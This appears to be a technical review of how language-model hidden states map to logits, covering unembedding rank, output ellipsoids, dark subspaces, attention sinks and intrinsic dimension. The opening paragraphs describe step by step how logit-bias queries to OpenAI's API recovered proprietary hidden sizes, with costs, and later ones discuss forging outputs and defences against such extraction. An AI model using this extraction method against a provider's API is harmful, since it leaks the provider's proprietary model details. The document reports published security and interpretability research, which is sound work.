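OpenAI's interface returned only the five highest log-probabilities, but it let users add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding a large bias B to four tokens lifts them into the top five alongside a reference token. Subtracting the reference token's log-probability and B from a lifted token's log-probability gives the difference between their original logits. Repeating this across the vocabulary gives every token's logit relative to the reference token. Carlini and colleagues found hidden sizes of 1,024 for OpenAI's ada and 2,048 for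 babbage, at a cost of one and two dollars, and OpenAI confirmed both. They also recovered the size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI asked them not to publish. The same outputs reveal W up to multiplication by an unknown d × d matrix, because the coordinates of the hidden states can be chosen freely.

In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) collected nearly 6,000 outputs from GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that their singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the model's true hidden size was 4,096, because hidden sizes are often powers of two and faulty outputs can only add dimensions. About 500 faulty outputs would explain the difference. OpenAI and Google have since changed their interfaces to make such measurements harder.

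The measured rank is d or very close to it. The outputs can span d dimensions only if the final hidden states do too, so those states don't lie exactly in a flat subspace of much lower dimension. The stronger form of the claim about few dimensions, taken literally, is therefore false for the final layer of these models. The weaker form could still be true, because the states could resemble the curve of powers, which is one-dimensional but spans many dimensions.

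The rank also doesn't show how much each direction affects the predictions, because it counts every singular value that is clearly larger than rounding error. One defence that Carlini and colleagues propose exploits this by adding extra columns to W with small singular values and feeding them random noise. GPT-2 Small then appears to have 1,024 dimensions, although the extra ones barely affect its predictions.

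### Checking outputs against the ellipsoid

The subspace of possible outputs is specific enough to identify a model. In a test by Finlayson and colleagues, an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M lay in that checkpoint's subspace but not in those of the other checkpoints tested, including the ones just before and after it. But anyone who has collected d independent outputs can construct new ones in the same subspace without running the model. A stricter condition is that outputs must also lie on the ellipsoid created by the final normalization.

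To check whether an output lies on the ellipsoid, one reverses the last steps of the model by centring the log-probabilities, undoing W, subtracting the learned shift and dividing by the learned gains. With the sphere scaled to radius 1, an output of the model should give a vector of length 1, and the deviation from 1 serves as the distance to the ellipsoid. In the toy model, the logits (1.2, 1.6, −1.2, −1.6) give (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The list (2, 2, −2, −2) lies in the same plane but gives (1, 1), which has length 1.41, so the model cannot have produced it.

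In their later paper on the ellipsoid, Finlayson and colleagues ran this test on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss. Because these models have different vocabularies and subspaces, an output from one model would have failed another model's test for that reason alone. The researchers therefore first moved each output into the other model's subspace, keeping the probabilities of shared tokens as close as possible to their original values. Even then, each output was several orders of magnitude closer to the model that generated it than to the others. The test also distinguished the finished Olmo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint.

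This test requires the weights of the final layer. Without them, one has to fit the ellipsoid to the model's outputs. An ellipsoid in d dimensions is the solution set of a quadratic equation with d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, and each output supplies one linear equation for those coefficients. Five outputs are enough for the toy model, while a model with d = 4,096 needs 8,394,752. Solving n linear equations for n unknowns by standard methods takes on the order of n³ steps. Since n grows as d², the number of steps grows as d⁶, so doubling the hidden size multiplies the work by 64.

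Finlayson and colleagues fitted the ellipsoid of a one-million-parameter model with d = 64 and recovered its parameters accurately. Extrapolating from timings at up to 256 dimensions, they estimate that the fitting would take thousands of years on their 64 processors for a typical model with 70 billion parameters, though they warn against relying on the exact figure. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting enough outputs would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. No easier way to forge an output is known, but nobody has proved that fitting is the only way.

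The experiment confirms that the outputs of real models lie on the predicted surface to high precision, but it does not show how language determines where the states lie on it.

### Does the limit of d dimensions bind?

In 2017, Yang and colleagues hypothesized that language needs more dimensions than a hidden state has. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) provided later evidence on it in *Why do small language models underperform?* They froze everything before the unembedding in several trained models, then trained new unembeddings of limited rank on about 150 million tokens. Prediction got noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. This suggests that the unembedding limits models with a few hundred dimensions but isn't a major obstacle for wider ones.

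Godey and colleagues also estimated the rank of language itself. For three datasets, they counted which tokens follow each sequence of four tokens and put the resulting probabilities into a matrix with one row per sequence. An approximation of rank 1,000 to 2,000 halved the error, which became negligible only at rank 10,000 to 15,000. These numbers support the hypothesis less strongly than they seem to, because the softmax bottleneck limits the rank of log-probabilities, and the study measured the rank of probabilities. The two ranks can differ a lot. In the toy model, the logits have rank 2, but the states (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) give four lists of probabilities, none of which is a linear combination of the others.

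*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) uses logits to compare the Pythia models' predictions with counts of the tokens that followed each context in their training data. Across about 84,000 contexts that occur many times in that data, Izzo found a nearly perfect match in 20%. To test whether limited rank explains the rest, Izzo replaced the transformer with a freely adjustable vector for each context and fitted these vectors and a new unembedding directly to the counts. Each vector had 2,560 numbers, the hidden size of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. The result was far closer to the counts than even the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, was at the end of its training. A limit of 2,560 dimensions therefore doesn't explain the models' errors on these contexts.

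However, the fit is easier than a real model's task because it has 2,560 free numbers for each context, whereas a transformer has to compute its state from the text using the same weights for every context. Training also involved about 300 billion predictions. Izzo points out that the 84,000 contexts account for roughly 254 billion occurrences in the corpus, but leaves open whether the low rank would persist with more distinct contexts.

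Godey and Artzi (2026) argue in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a narrow unembedding can also obstruct learning, even when it doesn't rule out any distribution the model needs. In training, the error signal starts as V numbers, one for each logit. The number is the predicted probability minus 1 for the token that actually came next, and the predicted probability for every other token. To reach the earlier layers, this signal passes backwards through W, which reduces it to d numbers and removes any part perpendicular to all columns of W.

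Godey and Artzi measured the part of the signal that disappears in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, and found that it has 95 to 99% of the signal's length. The surviving part has 14 to 31% of the length, not 1 to 5%, because the squares of perpendicular lengths add. A randomly oriented subspace would keep about as much. For Llama 3 70B, with d = 8,192 and 128,256 tokens, it would keep the square root of 8,192/128,256, or 25%. Surprisingly, training doesn't improve on this by much, even though a small number of well-chosen dimensions could capture 50 to 70% of the signal.

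To test how the rank of the unembedding affects training, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters on 11 billion tokens. All had the same layers, with 4,096 dimensions, but the rank of the unembedding ranged from 32 to 4,096. Every increase in rank lowered the loss, including the last one from 2,048 to 4,096. The full-rank model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after 700 million tokens, about 16 times faster.

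That experiment can't separate the two explanations, because a lower rank restricts both what the model can express and what it can learn. A second experiment comes closer to separating them. It uses an artificial language in which each text is a single symbol repeated. Two dimensions are enough to express this language with any number of symbols, because the rows of W can point in different directions around a circle. A transformer with d = 576 learned the language when it had 1,024 symbols. With 131,072 symbols, the transformer failed at every learning rate tried, although each symbol appeared about 300 times on average in training.

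Together, these results suggest that the limit on what a model can express matters mainly for narrow models, while the width of the unembedding affects the speed of learning even well above 1,000 dimensions. The evidence for the effect on learning speed comes from short training runs and one very artificial language, so how much this effect harms a fully trained model is uncertain. Predictions also get worse when the rank of the head falls below about 1,000, which suggests that they depend on roughly that many flat directions in the final state, far more than the 10 to 40 dimensions that some estimates give for the intrinsic dimension.

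### Predictions over longer continuations

Everything so far concerns one token at a time. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) examines how a text affects the model's predictions across all its possible continuations. These predictions form an extended logit matrix, with a row for each history, such as "The meeting is on", and a column for each pairing of a possible continuation with a candidate for the token after it. In the row for this history, the column for "Monday at" and "noon" holds the log-probability of "noon" after "The meeting is on Monday at", minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary.

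The softmax bottleneck does not force this extended matrix to have low rank. In a model with d = 1, the centred logits are always a multiple of one fixed list, but the multiplier can be any number for each combination of history and continuation. The table of these multipliers, with histories as rows and continuations as columns, can therefore have full rank, which is very large for long texts. If the extended matrix does have low rank, the cause must be what the model has learned or the layers before the unembedding.

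Golowich and colleagues built such matrices from up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations, keeping the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation. They used text from Wikipedia, scientific papers, code and other sources, and tested five trained models, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The singular values fell roughly as a power law, with the i-th proportional to i^(−α). The exponent α was slightly above 1/2 for most matrices and 0.536 for OLMo-7B. When α is above 1/2, a fixed rank is enough to achieve a given relative error however large the matrix becomes, whereas below 1/2 the necessary rank grows in proportion to the matrix. For an untrained OLMo-1B, α was about 0.374, so the low-rank structure comes from training, unlike the ellipsoid.

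An exponent so close to the threshold of 1/2 is weak evidence for a small rank, though. Under the power law, the relative error of the best rank-r approximation shrinks as r^(1/2 − α). With α = 0.536, halving the error would take a rank more than 200 million times as large. Golowich and colleagues also report that α tends to fall slightly as they add histories and continuations, and a drop of only 0.036 would bring it to the threshold.

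Their second measurement is more convincing because it compares predictions directly. They replaced the matrix with a low-rank approximation, applied the softmax, and computed the average KL divergence from the model's real predictions. For ranks from 5 to 500, this error also fell as a power law, with much the same behavior for larger matrices. The approximation is therefore useful at moderate ranks, though no small rank makes it exact.

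Low rank means that many rows are nearly combinations of other rows. If a history's row is 0.7 times one row plus 0.3 times another, the same weights give its predictions for every continuation in the matrix. Golowich and colleagues tested whether such relations depend on the continuations used to find them. When they shuffled the tokens of all continuations into nonsense, the relations before and after overlapped much more than expected by chance. Different trained models also shared many of the relations.

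Their generation experiment puts these relations to use. The aim is to continue a target text with OLMo-1B while running the model only on other texts. It has two stages:

1. A regression finds coefficients that express the target's row as a combination of the rows of 40,000 other histories.
2. For each new token, the model runs on each of those histories followed by the tokens generated so far. The procedure combines the resulting logits with the coefficients, applies the softmax and draws a token.

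The researchers generated 250 continuations of 15 tokens each for 50 targets from Wikipedia. One target introduced a radio station in Oklahoma, and the continuation named an owner and another station whose programme it was relaying. The total KL divergence from the model's own predictions was lower than for all three comparison methods: OLMo-1B with only the last five tokens visible, an earlier training checkpoint, and the same procedure with coefficients fitted to the next token alone. Text from the last method usually began well and then lost coherence, as expected if the single-step limit were the only structure available. Shuffling the 40,000 histories into nonsense made the text worse, but the text often still used information from the target, and the divergence remained below that of the comparison methods.

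The first stage runs the model on the target followed by many different continuations, because the regression needs the target's row. Golowich and colleagues expect that a second model could supply the coefficients, but they did not test this. The combination uses 40,000 histories, so its success doesn't show that a few dozen or a few hundred numbers are enough to describe a text.

Golowich and colleagues prove that the extended matrix has rank at most d, for every way of dividing a text of fixed length into history and continuation, if and only if a simple linear machine can reproduce the model. The machine keeps a vector of d numbers, multiplies it by a matrix that depends on the latest token and its position, and computes the next logits linearly from the result. This vector contains everything about the history that affects later predictions. They also give an efficient algorithm for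 learning such a machine from its logits, which *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) extends to logits that are only approximately known. Real models have only approximately low rank, so such a machine describes them loosely at best. The result also concerns only linear dimension and leaves open whether the vectors would form a curved surface.

### Agreement between models

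If different models learn the same relations between texts, texts with similar outputs in one model should also have similar outputs in another. Picozzi tested this on ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers and two other kinds of network. He ran each model on the same set of contexts and computed the distance between every two of its next-token distributions, measured along the shortest path under the Fisher metric. He then checked whether the order of the pairs of contexts, from nearest to farthest, was the same in two models. The models don't need a shared vocabulary for this, because each distance is computed within one model.

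Picozzi found a mean rank correlation between models of 0.88 for outputs, 0.62 for middle-layer states and 0.61 for last-layer states. The outputs agreed better than the hidden states in all 29 pairs of models that differed in both family and tokenizer. To rule out an effect of the tokenizers, Picozzi converted each prediction into probabilities for the next byte of text, and the agreement between models with different tokenizers was 0.91. Accounting for similar spelling or for simple word-sequence statistics removed at most 2% of the agreement.

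Little information can get lost between the last layer's states and the logits, so the gap between 0.61 and 0.88 must come mostly from how one measures distance.

Good models should also produce similar outputs because they are all trained to approximate the same text. Picozzi supports this explanation with an experiment in which networks of three designs each learned pairs of artificial languages that had the same token frequencies but different rules. Changing the language reproduced more than 99% of the intended difference in output geometry, while changing the network design had almost no effect on it. The shared output geometry therefore mainly reflects language, and it doesn't show that the models reach their predictions in the same way.

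Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, look for agreement between models at their internal layers. For each word, they compute the direction at a given layer that most increases the word's logit at the same or later positions, averaged over many texts. They do this by backpropagating the word's row of W through the later layers. They compare how these directions are arranged in 23 language models from five families, using a score that is 0 for unrelated arrangements and 1 for arrangements of the same shape.

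Between families, the score rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end. The rows of W alone gave 0.64, so the later layers add some agreement that the unembeddings don't have. Murphy and Brostow also fitted a rotation from one model's directions to another's on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Adding the rotated directions to the second model's states promoted the intended words 92% as effectively as the best linear map, which may also stretch and shear.

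The good fit of a rotation, like the moderate agreement between middle layers, is evidence about the coordinates that training tends to produce. It is consistent with the freedom to choose coordinates. The two studies' scores are not on a common scale, because the first compares distances between contexts and the second compares angles between word directions. The second study also uses the models' weights, because output probabilities don't contain the derivatives of a middle layer.

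### What outputs cannot show about earlier layers

Outputs can preserve a surprising amount of what earlier layers represent. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested how well a trained classifier can predict attributes of the input that the model wasn't asked about. One classifier received the two highest logits at every layer, computed as if that layer were the last. Another received as many values from the final layer alone. The two sets of values contained very similar information, and even the top 20 final logits allowed better predictions than chance.

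Predicting an attribute from the output doesn't show where or how the model computed it. If one model did weekday arithmetic on a circle and another looked up each answer separately, but both gave identical probabilities for every prompt, no measurement of outputs alone could tell them apart. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their method for recovering the final layer to the layer before it, because the computation between the two is not linear.

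Outputs also reveal little about directions that W barely amplifies. Such a direction adds a small singular value to the stack of outputs, and rounding may hide it, as with the 11 missing dimensions of GPT-2 Small. In a middle layer, such a direction may still affect predictions at later positions. The extended logit matrix includes later predictions, so it can pick up some of these delayed effects, but it can't attribute them to a direction or a layer. That requires removing parts of the state inside the model.

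## Which parts of the hidden state affect the next token

### Reading earlier layers with the output layer

Experimenters can read or replace parts of a hidden state as well as remove them. The simplest reading tool is the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the final normalization, the unembedding and the softmax to the state after a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. For the prompt "The meeting is on", applying it after each layer gives one next-token distribution per layer, which shows the depth at which "Monday" becomes likely.

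The method works to some extent because layers only add to the residual stream, so a middle state and the final state share many terms. But a middle layer need not represent "Monday" in the direction that W uses for it. The tuned lens (Belrose et al., 2023) therefore learns a linear map and an added constant for each layer, trained to make the distribution computed from the mapped state as close as possible to the model's final distribution.

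Both lenses relate an intermediate hidden state to the next token at the same position, so they can miss information that only later positions use. The logit lens also misses information in directions that barely change the logits, even if later layers depend on it.

### How strongly the unembedding amplifies each direction

The singular value decomposition finds these directions. For any W, it gives d perpendicular directions in hidden-state space, each with a singular value. A step of length 1 along one of them moves the list of logits by a distance equal to its singular value. Steps along different directions in this set move the logits in perpendicular directions, so their effects don't overlap.

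Both singular values of the toy model are 2.83, so it amplifies every direction equally. Suppose we replace its tokens with four words. The row for "cup" is (2, 0.3), the row for "glass" is (2, −0.3), and the rows for the other two words are (−2, 0.3) and (−2, −0.3). A unit step to the right now changes the logits by (2, 2, −2, −2), which has length 4. A unit step upward changes them by (0.3, −0.3, 0.3, −0.3), which has length only 0.6, so the vertical direction is weakly amplified.

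Cancedda (2024) reports in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* that one singular value of LLaMA 2 13B's unembedding matrix is far larger than the rest, and its direction mostly reflects how common each token is. The other singular values decline slowly until a drop at the very end. The drop is sharper in GPT-2 Small, where Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that the singular values fall almost to zero around the 755th of 768. This fits the 757 dimensions that Carlini and colleagues recovered from the model's outputs.

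### Attention sinks, confidence and context

Cancedda sorted the directions of LLaMA 2 models by singular value, divided them into twenty equal bands and named the last band, the 5% that W amplifies least, the dark subspace. Cancedda initially guessed that models keep long-range information there, where it would hardly affect the next prediction. To test whether these directions matter, Cancedda removed them after one layer at a time and measured the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the actual next token. In the 13-billion-parameter model, removing them in the first half of the network increased the loss more than removing random directions did.

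The main cause was the first token. An attention head's weights always sum to one, so the head must assign weight to some tokens even when none has relevant information to copy. Trained models put much of this weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the feedforward network at layer 3 adds a very long vector to the first token's state, almost entirely within the dark subspace. Other positions can then attend to that token without copying much that affects their own predictions.

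Cancedda checked this explanation by swapping the dark components between two prompts at matching positions instead of removing them. Every prompt starts with the same special token, whose state can't depend on what follows, so the swap changed every position except the first. The loss no longer depended sharply on the last band. When Cancedda removed the components from the first token alone, the sharp dependence returned. With the dark subspace left intact, removing another 25% of all directions after layer 12 raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74.

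Stolfo and colleagues found a different use for directions that W barely amplifies. Each neuron in a feedforward network's hidden layer adds a fixed vector, scaled by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Some last-layer neurons, called entropy neurons, add long vectors that lie almost entirely in these weakly amplified directions. The vectors barely change the logits directly, but they lengthen the state just before the final normalization, which then shrinks the state's other components.

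For example, the original toy model could have a third coordinate that W ignores. If a neuron adds a component along that coordinate equal in length to the rest of the state, the total length grows by a factor of 1.41, and the normalization divides the first two coordinates by that factor. A's logit falls from 1.2 to 0.85, and B's falls from 1.6 to 1.13. B is still the most likely token, but its probability drops from 0.56 to 0.50.

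To test this mechanism in GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the change in loss, first with the normalization recomputed and then with its divisor frozen. Freezing the divisor removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made little difference for 100 random neurons. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) reports a related signal in Gemma 2 2B, found with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Removing one pair of these directions, which lie partly in the least amplified part of the space, made the model more confident, and the effect was much smaller with the divisor frozen.

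Middle layers also seem to use the dark subspace at positions other than the first. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, October 2026) tested this in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by disturbing the subspace at those positions, always leaving the first token unchanged. In one test, the models read 64 random tokens and then the same 64 again, which they can normally predict by copying. Swapping the dark components between sequences in four consecutive layers reduced Qwen's copying accuracy almost to zero across a wide range of layers. Copying mostly survived a control in which the researchers instead disturbed directions with medium singular values, using enough of them to harm the prediction of ordinary text equally.

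The researchers also tested passages containing a false statement that conflicts with what the model learned in training. The table gives the share of examples in which a model preferred the answer in the passage. For yes/no questions about cities without a passage, it gives the share in which the model preferred the correct answer. In these tests, the researchers shuffled the components between positions in layers 20 to 23.

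| Model and test | Unchanged | Medium directions shuffled | Dark directions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, false passage | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, false passage | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Strengthening the dark component made both models rely more on the passage, although in Llama this effect peaked at a small increase and then declined. The shuffling seems to impair use of the context in general, because it made the remembered answer and an unrelated wrong answer more likely by almost the same amount.

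This may be consistent with Cancedda's finding that exchanging dark components does little harm. Kuleshova and colleagues also saw little change in the loss on ordinary text, where most tokens don't need to be copied from far back. Cancedda's prompts averaged 33 tokens, which left little distant context. The size of the effect in current models is less certain, because the effect is much weaker in one of the two models.

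### Small logit changes between likely tokens

The effects of weakly amplified directions described so far are indirect, through attention or the normalization. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested at the final layer whether weakly amplified directions also affect the next token directly, and found that they have a substantial effect.

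Xu measures a change to the state in two ways. The logit distance D is the squared length of the change in the logits, after subtracting their average. The Fisher term F is half the squared length under the Fisher metric, so it approximates the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. If Δ_t is the change in the logit of token t, both are sums over pairs of tokens:

D = (1/V) Σ (Δ_s − Δ_t)²

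F = ½ Σ p(s) p(t) (Δ_s − Δ_t)²

D weights all pairs of tokens equally, and in nearly all of them at least one token is implausible. F weights each pair by the product of its two tokens' probabilities, so it depends almost entirely on the few pairs in which both tokens are plausible.

Xu's example is the unfinished sentence "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" are equally likely next tokens. Raising the logit of "cup" by ε and lowering that of "glass" by ε gives D = 2ε² and F = ε²/2. The same change to the logits of two very unlikely tokens gives the same D, but F is almost zero.

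In the toy version with these words, "cup" and "glass" each have almost half the probability at the state (2, 0). A short step to the right raises both logits equally, which barely changes the prediction. An upward step of the same length changes the logits much less (D is 44 times smaller), but it raises the logit of "cup" relative to "glass", so F is about 17 times larger.

The experiments cover ten models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Each read 1,536 web documents of 128 tokens and predicted the next token. Xu computed an average state from 512 of the documents and used the other 1,024 as tests. In each test document, Xu replaced the part of the state in the least amplified of twenty bands with its average, removing only what was specific to the document. For comparison, Xu did the same in eight random subspaces with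 the same number of directions and rescaled each change to the same length.

Singular values depend on the choice of coordinates. Xu treats the learned gains of the final normalization as part of W, which fixes the coordinates up to rotations and reflections, and these don't affect singular values. When Xu instead defined the band after the gains, the main result held in every model except the smallest, Pythia-70M.

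In all ten models, the change in the weakest band moved the logits less than random changes of equal length, with D at 9 to 29% of the random value. Yet the KL divergence was several times larger on average (3.5 and 4.1 times in the two Qwen models), and the loss rose several times as much. The most likely token changed in 25 to 48% of documents, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29% for random changes. The confidence mechanism of Stolfo and colleagues can't explain this, because Xu kept the normalization's divisor fixed. In further tests on other positions, code and instruction-tuned models, letting the divisor vary raised the KL ratio by at most 21%.

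The results vary widely between documents. Per unit of logit distance, F was larger for the weakest band than for random changes in 83 to 93% of documents. But replacing the weakest band moves the logits so much less that its KL divergence was larger in only 47 to 68% of documents. The median difference in loss from random changes was between −0.13 and 0.02 nats (one nat is a factor of 2.7 in probability). The 10% of documents with the largest excess loss accounted for 63 to 115% of the total excess; the share can exceed 100% because the excess can be negative in other documents. Replacing this part of the state is therefore about as harmful as a random change of the same size in a typical document, but far more harmful in a minority of documents.

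Xu then computed the ratio F/D for each of the twenty bands, relative to random changes, and called the result the consequence spectrum. It stays within about a factor of two of 1 for most bands and rises steeply over the last few. In one set of runs, the last band reached 12 to 38. For a step along a single direction, D and F both contain the square of the singular value, which cancels in the ratio, so small singular values alone don't cause the rise. The cancellation leaves half the variance, among the likely tokens, of the pattern of logit changes. The ratio is high when the likely tokens vary more along a direction than the whole vocabulary does.

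To see whether this happens in the weakest band, Xu took the difference between the rows of the two most likely tokens and measured the share of its squared length that lay in the band. The average share was several times the 5% expected for a random direction, and the excess loss appeared mainly in documents where the share was above 5%. Most of this increase applies to common tokens in general. For two tokens drawn according to their average probability, the share was already 7 to 11 times as large as for two drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. For the two most likely tokens, it was larger by a further factor of 1.3 to 1.6.

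A test with the softmax temperature supports this explanation. Raising the temperature divides all logits by a constant and makes the probabilities more even, so more pairs of tokens contribute to the KL divergence. At a temperature of 8, the KL divergence for the weakest band fell from several times the random value to between 9 and 30% of that value, almost exactly the ratio for D.

Names such as "dark subspace" and "effective null space" are therefore misleading about the next token. They describe the average effect over all logits, most of which belong to tokens the model would almost never produce. Xu cites two studies in which removing such directions changed top-token rankings or task accuracy very little. Xu repeated one of these removals in Llama-3.1-8B on web text, and the original top token stayed first in 47% of documents, compared with 68% after random removals of equal length.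 The prompts and scoring differed from those of the original study, which may explain part of the disagreement.

The strongly amplified directions still matter more in total. In nine of the ten models, replacing the strongest band raised the loss by 0.96 to 1.75 nats, at least as much as replacing the weakest, which raised it by 0.17 to 1.23. Llama was the exception, with an increase of 0.60 nats for the strongest band and 0.79 for the weakest. The evidence covers only short texts and models with up to 8 billion parameters.

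### A narrow region tied to the predicted token

Another way to look for the parts that matter is to start from the token that the model currently predicts. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, did this in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. At each layer, the method splits the hidden state into four perpendicular parts:

- the predictive part, which lies along the predicted token's row of W;
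- the discriminative part, which covers the few directions in which the states of different prompts vary most once the predictive part is gone;
- the situational part, which covers the next few such directions;
- the remainder, which has more than 99% of the dimensions.

Guda calls the first three parts together the prediction interface. Guda measures the size of each part with the participation ratio, which equals n when n directions have equal variance and the others have none. The ratio is lower when a few directions have most of the variance.

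On 224 prompts with one-token answers, the ten instruction-tuned models had a participation ratio of about 4 for the discriminative part and about 10.5 for the situational part. Neither ratio increased significantly with model width d, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. Guda concludes that wider models don't have a wider prediction interface and that the extra width goes to the remainder.

The method caps the discriminative part at 12 dimensions and the situational part at 16, but neither part reached its cap on the short-answer prompts, so the caps don't account for the result there. On a second set of 96 open-ended story openings, both parts reached their caps in all ten tuned models. Guda used the capped versions there for interventions and measured the size separately without a cap. The measured values for the discriminative part go up to 23.4, above its cap of 12.

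The prompts are a more serious problem, because the 224 short-answer prompts are only 14 questions in 16 wordings each. The differences between 14 questions span at most 13 dimensions, and the wordings vary in only four ways, so the discriminative part is likely to have few dimensions in a model of any width. Its average rose from 4 dimensions to 13.6 with the story openings, and Guda agrees that its size depends on how much the prompts require a model to distinguish. But 96 prompts can reveal at most 95 dimensions of variation, while the unembedding needs about 1,000 across ordinary text, according to Godey and colleagues.

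The evidence that the remainder grows with model width is also weak. The remainder's participation ratio was 36 and 43 in the two widest models, and 48 and 65 in the two narrowest. Only its number of coordinates grows with width, which is true by definition. With ten models, the correlation of 0.27 between width and the size of the discriminative part is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8. A few dimensions dominate the variation among these prompts in models of very different widths, but this doesn't establish that the part of the state relevant to prediction has a fixed size.

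The predicted token may also have little to do with this region. Its row of W is nearly perpendicular to the main directions of variation, at an average angle of 84 to 87 degrees, so removing it first should barely change which directions come next. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions makes a similar angle, about 87 degrees, with a given ten-dimensional subspace. Guda says the missing test is to start from another token's row or from a random direction.

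Guda's interventions give more direct evidence. Guda had ten instruction-tuned models continue 80 story openings and, about 70% of the way through the layers, applied a fixed random rotation within one set of directions at every step. This scrambles the information in those directions but preserves the overall size of the hidden state's component along them. The table shows how often the models gave a different kind of response, such as advice on writing the story, and how often their output was incoherent.

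| Directions rotated | Number | Different kind of response | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative part | 12 | 42.3% | 6.1% |
| Situational part | 16 | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Remainder, strongest variation between prompts | 33–51 | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Remainder, strongest variation from token to token | 64 (10 in one model) | 2.2% | 92.3% |
| Random | 12 | 1.5% | 2.1% |

When Guda rotated the discriminative part, the first token usually changed. Rotating the situational part left the first 5.6 tokens unchanged on average. The largest effect came from rotating the directions in which the remainder varies most from one token to the next. These directions are a tiny fraction of the remainder's dimensions, but rotating them almost always made the text incoherent. A part of the state can therefore be necessary for producing coherent text even if it is far from the predicted token's direction.

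Guda also scrambled the whole remainder once, at an early layer, and compared this with halving its length. Scrambling produced a KL divergence of 2.85 nats and halving only 0.047, which Guda takes as evidence that direction matters more than length. But scrambling also moves the vector farther, by about 1.4 times its length rather than 0.5 times. If the divergence grew with the square of the distance, this would explain a factor of about 8, while the measured ratio is about 60. The rest may come from a real difference between direction and length, or from the square rule failing for such large changes.

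### Projection at the final layer and at earlier layers

In GPT-2 Small, one can delete the dozen or so directions of the final state with singular values close to zero almost without changing any prediction. For these directions, the output layer is nearly a projection in the strict sense, but this isn't true of weakly amplified directions in general. When Xu removed the 20% of directions with the smallest singular values, replacing the state's components there with their averages, the loss rose by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than after removing a random 20%. Removing the 20% with the smallest expected F raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.28 nats less than random removal did. A smaller final state can therefore preserve predictions fairly well if one chooses the directions by their effect on probabilities.

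Within a single context, the output layer comes close to projecting the hidden state onto very few dimensions. If only k tokens have noticeable probability, the Fisher matrix depends almost entirely on the differences between their rows of W, which span at most k − 1 dimensions. When "cup" and "glass" are the only candidates, a small change to the state affects the prediction only through its component along the difference between their rows. After another prompt, the candidates differ, so a different direction matters. A few dimensions can therefore determine each prediction, even though accurate prediction across all text needs about a thousand.

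At earlier layers, W doesn't determine which directions matter, because the remaining layers transform the state before W is applied. Attention sinks and the copying experiments show that a middle layer can depend on directions that barely affect the logit lens's output. Xu's measurements cover only the final state, so it is unknown whether the consequence spectrum has the same shape at earlier layers.

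Later layers can also repair a disturbed state, which makes null results hard to interpret. In one of Guda's tests, a single rotation at an early layer turned the discriminative part by about 102 degrees. In the seven models that don't route tokens through separate sub-networks, it was back within 2 degrees of its original orientation by the second-to-last layer. If such an intervention hardly changes the output, the disturbed part may be irrelevant, or the model may have rebuilt it from the rest of the state and from other positions.

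## Estimates of how many dimensions hidden states use

### Dimension from distances between neighbours

Removing directions from a hidden state shows how many linear dimensions are needed to preserve the model's predictions, but not whether the states form a curved set of much lower dimension within that linear space. Most researchers estimate that intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring states.

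The simplest method in common use, TwoNN, needs only the two nearest neighbours of each point. Call their distances r₁ and r₂, and suppose that the points in this neighbourhood evenly fill a patch of dimension m. The volume of a ball of radius r in m dimensions grows as r^m. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second, so the chance that it lies within a distance r₂/x is the ratio of the two volumes, (1/x)^m. The ratio of the distances therefore follows the law

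P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x^(−m)

On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of all points. In 20 dimensions this happens for about one point in a million, and the median second neighbour is only 3.5% farther away than the first. The law also implies that log(r₂/r₁) averages 1/m, so the estimated dimension is one over the mean log ratio. A mean of 0.05 gives 20, and 0.04 gives 25. Doubling every distance doesn't change the estimate, and the density of points can vary as long as it is nearly constant out to each point's second neighbour. A related maximum-likelihood method, MLE, averages log ratios over more neighbours, often 10 or 20.

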